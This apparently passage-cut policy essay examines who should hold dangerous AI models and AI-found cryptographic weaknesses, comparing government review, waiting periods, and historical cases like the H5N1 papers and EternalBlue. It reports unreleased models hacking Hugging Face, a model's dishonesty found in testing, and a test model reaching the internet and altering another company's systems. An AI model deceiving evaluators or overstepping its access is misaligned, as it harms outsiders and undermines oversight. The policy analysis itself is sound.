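Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The models were in a developer's custody at the time, and nobody had to steal their weights. The incident supports the remark by Anthropic's spokesperson that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer that tests or uses a dangerous model runs it on connected machines, gives it tools and lets it take actions,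 whereas a model stored on an encrypted drive in a safe is not running at all.

The problem is worse because the developer would bear only part of the loss from a leak. In the worked example above, the expected loss was 20. Suppose the developer would bear a tenth of this, through damages and lost reputation, and others would bear the rest. The developer's own expected loss is then 2. If internal use is worth 5 to the company, it expects to gain 3 by holding and using the model, even if releasing the model would never be right, while everyone together, including the company, expects to lose 15.

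Commercial pressure can also lead a developer to decide too early that a model is safe, because it earns nothing from customers while it withholds the model. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Which pressure is stronger depends on whether the company expects to earn more by selling access or by keeping the advantage to itself, and that calculation has little to do with public safety.

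In September, OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a more capable model because of its own researchers' findings, which counts somewhat against this pessimism. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, thought that this was right but hardly remarkable, since nobody would expect a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. OpenAI also had a successor on the way, so it may have given up less than it seemed to.

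### The case for the developer

The best argument for leaving a model with its developer is that moving it creates another copy. The developer cannot prove that it has erased its own copy, so a thief may then have two organisations to steal from, as well as a chance to steal the model during the transfer. Transferring a recipe achieves even less, because the people who discovered it still remember it.

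The developer also understands the model better than anyone else. OpenAI's staff found GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty because they had tests for dishonesty and an earlier model for comparison. They can repeat those tests after changing the model, and they have the machines to run it. A government agency or an escrow company would have to hire people with these skills, probably from the developers, before it could do more than store the model securely.

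Outside testers have made mistakes too. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a test of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 by Irregular, the security company mentioned earlier. Because of a misconfiguration, the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after releasing the model. An independent holder that only stored the weights would not run this risk, but one that also tested them might.

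The developer's expertise is a better reason to let it run the tests than to let it decide when custody ends. Keeping an encrypted drive safe requires good locks and honest staff, but no knowledge of how the model works. The argument that transferring the weights means copying them is harder to answer, but it does not apply if the weights stay where they are and someone else can veto their use.

### Government review before release

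Outsiders know little about how developers make these decisions. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. Baronchelli noted that the information OpenAI released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

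The US government has begun to provide a partial check. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to briefly suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, which the company had already released publicly. It then set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google took part in this process with its Argon model. The day before Google announced Argon, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police the risks of their own systems.

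Few details of the vetting process were public in August, when MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, called it secretive. MacCarthy also thought it was voluntary in name only, since a company that refused to cooperate might face export controls or some other intervention. If so, the government can probably get access to most models it wants to see. But when the government relies on such a threat rather than a legal power, a company does not know in advance what standard it has to meet, and the public cannot tell whether the government objected to a release, or why.

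The process apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can reverse such a release, so it would seem to need a review most. The usual objection is that a review would be pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that a government could still prevent the main hosting and cloud companies from offering a dangerous model. That restriction would constrain ordinary companies more effectively than a hostile state, which needs to download the weights only once.

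A review before release may also never begin if the developer decides not to release the model, however much the company uses it internally. This gap matters more for custody. OpenAI publishes some information about internal use for models it releases, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. Outsiders may not even know that an unreleased model exists.

### A proposed waiting period

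In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

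The waiting period is a limited version of the rule that a custodian must not use what it holds. It delays using the model for AI research, the use that could increase the danger fastest, because a model that speeds up that research brings forward an even stronger one. If a company trains a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover a third to a half of the time between models. Evaluators could use the wait to look for the kinds of dishonesty that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

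The rule would be hard to enforce in borderline cases. For example, Google's agents freed memory in its data centres, and the company could use the spare capacity to train its next model. Someone would have to decide whether that counts as helping to build it. Evaluators inside the laboratory could check the logs of what staff asked the model to do, provided the developer could not edit those logs. But the developer could still use the model for everything else, including products and scientific research. After 90 days it could use the model for AI research too, even if nobody had decided that the model was safe, unless the government intervened.

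Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading laboratory proposes the rules, since a large company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small one. But a waiting period for much stronger models would mainly affect the companies that have them, including Anthropic. The plan is only a proposal, so for now each developer decides how soon to start using a withheld model.

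## Custody by the discoverers and a government: the 2026 cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported them to the US government and have since consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies and the government now share custody of the findings under terms that are mostly secret.

### From discovery to announcement

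Much of modern encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from their product takes vastly longer. A much faster way to reverse such a calculation would weaken every system that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings concerned the underlying mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code would not remove the problem.

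The two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They have not named the affected systems, but they ruled out the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST published to withstand future quantum computers. Those standards replace older public-key systems, which let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line, so the weaknesses are probably in the older systems.

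*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks with the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The officials came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government. The Trump administration then asked the companies to pause the work.

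VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that they had (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One source said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, and news of a pause at OpenAI appeared at the end of that month.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Newsweek reported that the NSA did not specify which systems were at risk (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic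 and OpenAI, endorsed the faster transition that day. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had made the discoveries.

### What the companies disclose and withhold

Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not explain why the timelines are sensitive, but a likely reason is that timelines show how hard the search was. Anthropic was more open in July about an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody yet relied on. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company's Mythos Preview model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. A rival who reads this learns that a similar search may take only days. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

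The companies have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards meant to stop their models, including those they use only internally, from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption methods. They have not said how many people still have access or who approves it.

Defenders could act without the details, because the remedy is to replace the old methods altogether. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. Operators who cannot upgrade yet may use a larger version of an established method, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken the unapproved methods.

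The companies are bringing forward their migration to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027, and their critical systems will finish earlier. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. An outsider might reasonably conclude that the people who know the details consider the migration more urgent than the official deadlines suggest.

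This partial disclosure had drawbacks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. A list of methods to abandon can also show attackers where to look for weaknesses, even if most of the methods turn out to be sound.

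Replacing the old methods does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. In 2026, for example, a foreign service might intercept a diplomatic message that must stay secret for 25 years. If the message was encrypted with one of the weak methods, the recipe would have to stay hidden until 2051, even if the sending ministry changed its encryption in 2027.

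### Why a recipe is hard to hold

The security measures that work for weights protect a recipe only while it stays in files. Two-person approval can keep a lone insider away from the weights, but someone who has understood a recipe can repeat it alone. The number of people who know it also rarely falls, because employees who leave take it with them and may join a competitor. A custodian cannot take back that knowledge, though it can ask them for promises of secrecy and threaten penalties.

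Even a vague hint can help a rival. Research groups used to need a reason to spend years on a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, but groups with a strong AI model need only enough confidence to spend some computing time. The news that two laboratories have succeeded gives them that confidence. Clues were circulating before the announcements, in employees' social media posts and in claims from researchers who said they had seen findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*.

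The separate discoveries are also discouraging for a custodian. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory with a comparable model could probably find them too. If they did not, more weaknesses exist than either company found alone, and perhaps others that neither has found. The evidence is less worrying if the companies used similar techniques that rivals lack.

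A model that has found a recipe once can probably find it again, so deleting the notes and files achieves little if staff can still ask the same model the same question. Custody of the recipe has to include the model's weights and some control over what people ask the model to do. That control has to extend to later models, which may find the recipe faster or from a vaguer prompt.

Anthropic and OpenAI are attempting this with the safeguards they are adding, but these are difficult to design. A cryptographer testing a new standard and a spy attacking an old one may ask for the same calculation. Blocking both would deprive defenders of a useful tool, but if the safeguard exempts users who say they are defenders, a spy can say so too. Neither company's safeguards apply to a foreign developer's model or to one whose weights anyone can download.

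It is uncertain how soon a rival could reach the same findings. Some estimates in the Reuters report put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the companies already had some of the findings at the end of August, a rival 90 days behind could have had a similar model by the end of November, before the government had warned anyone. But the estimates are about models' general abilities, and a rival would also have to choose the right problem and use enough computing power on it.

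### The government's part

Custody here includes a request to stop making new recipes as well as guarding existing ones. The NSA is also considering permanent rules and has shared its proposals with AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News. The rules would require people in the industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and require developers to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

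Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be legal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for contractors who do secret work, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Such a rule would be the tightest US restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

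A clearance rule would reduce the number of people who could legally learn a recipe, which is what a custodian wants. But the AI companies employ experts from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. They could no longer help with the work, but they would still remember it and could reveal it. A researcher who expects to lose access may prefer to take the next idea to a laboratory abroad.

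The NSA's influence apparently extends well beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the vetting process that MacCarthy called secretive has already stopped releases, and outsiders cannot tell which ones or why.

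### Should the research stop?

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack method that hasn't been developed. When the companies approached the government, they thought they could plausibly break encryption but had not done so. Once a model has produced a working attack, people know the method and a company's computers store it, and no later order can undo that. Each further discovery is another thing to guard during the years it takes to replace the world's encryption.

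Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and build on it. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If they are, a discovery made in California to protect American systems could help a foreign service attack those systems within weeks. The NSA also has thousands of people with relevant skills and long practice at keeping such secrets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees that the government should make these decisions, and calls code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

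Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordination with security agencies and considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have openly tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common among cryptographers.

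Her distinction between caution in disclosure and caution in discovery works only if someone can keep an undisclosed discovery safe. If state hackers can read the companies' files, quietly finding a weakness may amount to giving it to the hackers. If the companies can protect their files, or if rivals will find the same weakness within months, it is better to keep searching, since defenders at least learn about the problem first. The dispute is therefore largely about how well the companies can guard a secret and how far behind their rivals are, and the public has poor evidence on both.

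*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that restrictions would leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, points to the government's record. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would have held for use in authorised investigations. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually dropped the proposal. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys in order to weaken it.

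Security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. Companies that sell AI models have an obvious reason to oppose limits on what customers can do with them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused their own work, but their joint statement quoted Goldwasser's argument against slowing research, so they may regard the pause as temporary at best.

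A long pause would also make safety testing worse. Anthropic and OpenAI test models for cryptographic skill partly to learn what they can do before release. A company that stops looking for weaknesses may release a model without knowing that the model can find them, and its users would then do the search. A narrower rule could let a small team keep testing new models on isolated machines while stopping the wider effort to turn partial results into working attacks. The boundary would be hard to draw because the most convincing test of whether a model can break a system is to have it try.

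### The lattice papers

On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods behind several post-quantum standards. These results, also produced by an unreleased model, are unrelated to the weaknesses Anthropic is withholding and went through a very different review.

The main result is a new attack that requires a large quantum computer. In simplified form, the number of steps it takes grows like n^(p(k) log n), where n is the size of each block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks and p is a polynomial. For a fixed k, the number grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But NIST's two main lattice standards keep n at 256 and raise k to increase security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even their smallest versions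 would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.

The assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, which advises on how to disclose a break and plan for its effects. Its 21 named members serve in a personal capacity. Most are academics, and they work in the United States, Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. Anthropic gave several members the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also showed the results to the US government. CIRG's members concluded that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice, though they expected others to improve it. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods and adding new standards based on different mathematics.

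Even this review leaked, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the outlet Unchained. Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that about 20 specialists met at MIT and that Anthropic sent out roughly 26 results. By his account, the company planned to publish on 25 November, then on 27 November, and published on 30 November. He blamed careless leaks, saying that too many people were involved and that they used Slack instead of an encrypted messaging service.

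By the last weekend of the month, people were speculating online that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would let an attacker impersonate almost any website. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) described the rumours as apocalyptic. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that CIRG went public on 29 November, while the rumours were circulating. Some of them may have come from the other findings, which were still secret. Anyone with the training could check the lattice papers once they appeared, but rumours about the withheld weaknesses are harder to settle because outsiders cannot compare them with the facts.

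| | Weaknesses in current cryptography | Lattice results |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed them | The two companies and US agencies | CIRG members and the US government, then the public |
| For how long | Some months so far, with no announced end | Two weeks for CIRG before publication |
| Who could object | The government, in private | CIRG members, in private before publication and in public afterwards |
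| Who decided on disclosure | The companies, in close consultation with the government | Anthropic, apparently |
| What the public can read | General statements and advice | The papers and an independent assessment |

The comparison makes the lattice review look somewhat better than it should, because publishing an impractical attack is easy. The July findings in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) did not affect any production system either. No comparable panel has yet shown in public how it would handle a weakness that attackers could soon use. CIRG's members had no veto, and Drake's account suggests that a panel trusted with such a weakness would need to be smaller and more careful. He said CIRG's organisers hope to turn it into an independent non-profit. If the NSA's clearance rule took effect, though, some CIRG members might be unable to see the results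 they would need to assess.

### How the arrangement fares on the five tests

No public evidence suggests that the methods themselves have leaked, which is the strongest point in the arrangement's favour. But each additional holder adds to the risk of a leak. If Anthropic, OpenAI and the government all hold the same method, and each has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is almost 9 per cent. In the worked example above, holding stops being worthwhile once the total risk of a leak reaches 13.5 per cent. One holder would reach that limit in a little under five years, and three would reach it in about 19 months.

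Losing the attack method is a minor concern, since the discoverers remember it and their models could probably recover it. Someone should still keep a complete and accurate record, because cryptographers may need the exact method to confirm that a replacement system resists it.

Use of the findings by those who hold them is more troubling. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to exploit a weakness in common encryption as well as report it. The agency is pushing to replace weak methods, which is evidence that it doesn't want to preserve them. But many systems abroad will change slowly, and no public rule forbids the NSA from exploiting the findings in the meantime. Individuals could also misuse the findings. Anyone who knew before 2 December that the warning was coming could have made money by betting against bitcoin, though there is no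 public evidence that anyone did.

Outsiders can check almost nothing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST has issued only one statement, which names no algorithms, and that much of the cryptography community distrusts the NSA, the most useful source so far. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. This gives the people best able to criticise the arrangement a strong reason to keep quiet. The companies' joint statement contains no hashes, but they could at least publish a hash of each finding combined with a secret random number, to prove later what they knew and by what date.

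The public also cannot tell when the hold will end. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no release date, no condition for publication and no default rule. They did not mention statutory secrecy orders or the government's review of software flaws, either of which would at least supply a procedure. They could publish once the most important systems have changed their encryption, but under the schedules already announced, that could be 2027 for the companies' own systems or 2035 for the last US agencies. No public rule determines who decides if the companies and the government disagree about the date.

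## Secrecy orders, publication holds and vulnerability reviews

In 1934, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one atomic nucleus set off reactions in others. He feared what people might do with the idea, so he tried to give it to the government to keep it secret. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned him down on 8 October 1935, but the Admiralty, which ran the navy, accepted in February 1936.

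The Admiralty's hold lasted 13 years. In June 1949, an official in the Ministry of Supply's atomic energy division wrote to Szilard that his office saw no reason to continue it (Perrin, 1949). At Szilard's suggestion, the ministry first asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had no objection, and the specification came out in September.

Szilard's patent probably never contained much worth stealing. He wrote it before anyone had discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that makes a chain reaction practical. His examples used beryllium and carbon and would not have worked. Other scientists discovered fission in December 1938 without using his patent, and physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might follow. The Admiralty still kept its copy locked up for another decade.

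Szilard had more success with a secret that he and his colleagues kept themselves. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that physicists in America withheld several papers in 1940. One contained measurements showing that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But a single careful repeat of the experiment would have shown them that graphite worked.

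### Secrecy orders on patents

The United States has a permanent version of the Admiralty's arrangement. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors to disclose their inventions, even ones they funded themselves and own outright. The Act's chapter of the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, sets two thresholds for private inventions. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publication *might* harm national security, the defence agencies can inspect the application. If one of them concludes that publication *would* harm national security, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.

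Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that the current list is secret. The public 1971 edition includes solar generators and inflatable boats, so an inventor may not expect a secrecy order.

The Patent Office holds the application, and everyone who inspects it for a defence agency signs a dated acknowledgement that goes into the file. The inventor keeps the notes, any prototype and knowledge of the invention. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of order. One mainly controls exports, another requires the inventor to treat the contents like any other classified material, and a general order covers whatever the other two do not. An inventor who knowingly breaks an order can lose the patent and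 any claim to compensation, and faces up to a $10,000 fine, two years in prison or both.

An order lasts one year, but the agency that requested it can renew it any number of times by declaring that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime, an order lasts until one year after hostilities end. In a declared national emergency, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

Few secrecy orders end. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office statistics, counts 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Over the previous five years, the government issued 674 orders and lifted 81. In fiscal 2021 it lifted none. At the 2024 rate of 40 a year, lifting the existing orders would take about 160 years, even if the agencies issued no more. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives a more recent total of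 6,543, though it is a weaker source.

Most of these inventions came from government laboratories or contractors, who expected secrecy. Only 76 of the 674 new orders applied to private inventors. They can petition to have an order lifted, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to the defence agency that wanted the secrecy, which decides first. They can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects about five petitions a year, which suggests that most people either accept the secrecy or see no point in asking.

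Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If they cannot agree on a sum with the agency, it may pay them up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and they can sue for the rest. This is hard because they have to prove lost profits on something they could not show to customers. A congressional report found in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real", and Nestor thinks that is still true. One couple, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, settled with the Air Force for $63,000 over their invention for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

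The compensation rule also reveals a weakness in the custody. The Act's U.S. Code chapter exempts federal officers from its prohibitions when they act within their authority, and it allows the government to use what it has ordered others to keep secret, though the government must pay for that use.

An even larger gap for AI is that a secrecy order requires a patent application. A laboratory that finds a way to break a common encryption system has no reason to apply for a patent if it wants to keep the method secret, and it can publish the method without applying. At the time of the 1980 report, the NSA's director conceded that if a certain inventor had chosen an academic journal instead of the Patent Office, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." Developers are also unlikely to describe model weights in a patent.

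A worried discoverer also cannot force the government to take custody. Nestor describes an inventor, Farag, who asked for a secrecy order on his own method of enriching uranium, which he thought could help someone make nuclear bombs. The defence and energy departments refused. He sued, and the court called the threat from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized" to support a lawsuit. Farag may well have overrated his invention, but a researcher with a real discovery would have no more right to a custodian.

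### The H5N1 papers

In the second half of 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each held a manuscript that some biologists thought should not be published in full. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted the one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted the one to *Nature*. Both groups had made viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's group had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, and Kawaoka's group had altered a hybrid virus containing one H5N1 gene. About 60 per cent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though doctors had probably missed milder cases. H5N1 hardly ever spread from person to person, which had prevented a pandemic.

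The US government had funded the work and asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the experiments. It could not enforce this. The journals agreed to wait, but wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

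By then the journals were only two of many custodians. The researchers, their colleagues, the reviewers and the board's members had all seen at least one of the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September. In January 2012, he, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to a year. The pause kept new findings from adding to the problem while officials argued about the existing ones.

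The plan to share the details selectively failed. Its supporters reasoned that laboratories monitoring bird flu in Asia and Africa needed the list of mutations so they could look for them in wild viruses. But no organisation had the authority to decide which laboratories qualified, vet their staff in dozens of countries and punish anyone who passed the details on. American law also made selective sharing harder, because the government generally has to choose between classifying research and leaving it open. A restricted paper could also become subject to export controls and to requests under freedom of information law. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain, so a system that excluded Indonesian scientists would have been hard to defend.

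Even a well-run system might not have kept the secret for long. If a thousand people had received the details and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak within the year would have been about 63 per cent. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are easier to keep secret, since defenders do not need the details.

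The World Health Organization brought 22 people, mostly flu specialists, to Geneva in February. They concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full later than to publish redacted versions quickly. At the end of March, the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, and the government had just announced new rules for overseeing such research. The board also recognised that nobody had found a practical way to share the details selectively.

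Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, distrusted the reversal and complained in a letter to the government that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The specialists in Geneva, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, also had a professional interest in seeing flu research published.

The Dutch government held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology and required a licence. Fouchier applied for one under protest and got it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board's first recommendation. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, since making the virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill. Someone with a recipe for attacking encryption would need only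 a computer.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a standing procedure for a similar decision about software. When an agency learns of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the government can tell the maker, who can then repair it, or keep quiet so that spies and police can exploit it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides which. Officials created it in 2010, revived it in 2014 and published its charter in November 2017. The charter describes these steps:

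1. An agency that learns of a new, unpublicised flaw reports it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If one objects, specialists from the agencies have seven working days to negotiate.
4. If they fail, a board with members from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to more senior officials on the National Security Council.
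5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the maker within seven working days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year.

The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, and whether another method would work as well. It also considers relations with companies and other governments. The board can choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw.

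In principle, the default is disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But nothing happens automatically if the board misses a deadline or cannot agree. In the meantime, the flaw stays with the agency that found it.

The charter also exempts flaws that an agency has promised a foreign government or a company not to reveal. These go to the board's chair instead of through the ordinary review. This could matter for AI, because a developer might insist on confidentiality before showing the government what its model had found. The charter also makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in NSA-approved cryptography. The agency would then bring the case, run the secretariat and vote, even though it might want to use the flaw.

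In 2026 the process apparently still rests on the 2017 charter, which is government policy, not statute, so a president could change it without asking Congress. Since 2019, the law has required an annual report to Congress, part of it unclassified. According to the first published figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to withhold. The number it still withholds is secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review, but that percentage does not measure how serious the others were or how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it.

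A board estimating the risk of rediscovery has some figures from studies of software flaws. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 6 per cent of a stock of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who studied different software, put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent. The chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about a quarter at 6 per cent a year and two-thirds at 20 per cent. Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws, so the true rates are presumably higher now.

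### EternalBlue

The best-known failure of custody in this area involved EternalBlue, a tool the NSA built to exploit a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows. The tool let an operator take over a computer through Windows' file-sharing system. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The government has never said whether the flaw went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

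In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that exploited the flaw Microsoft had patched. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and displayed a demand for payment to restore them. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which did even more damage.

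Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The theft was worse in one way, because the NSA still had its tools. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got them.

The warning to Microsoft did limit the harm. Users had 59 days to install the repair before WannaCry, and those who did were safe from EternalBlue. Many did not, including hospitals with old equipment. A custodian who plans to disclose a flaw only after a theft therefore depends on users to install the repair before the thieves can act. The custodian also has to notice the theft, and the NSA may have noticed only because the Shadow Brokers boasted about it.

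Using a secret tool can also reveal it to others. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools starting in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed. If so, storing the tools more securely would not have kept them secret.

| | Secrecy order | H5N1 papers | Vulnerabilities Equities Process |
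|---|---|---|---|
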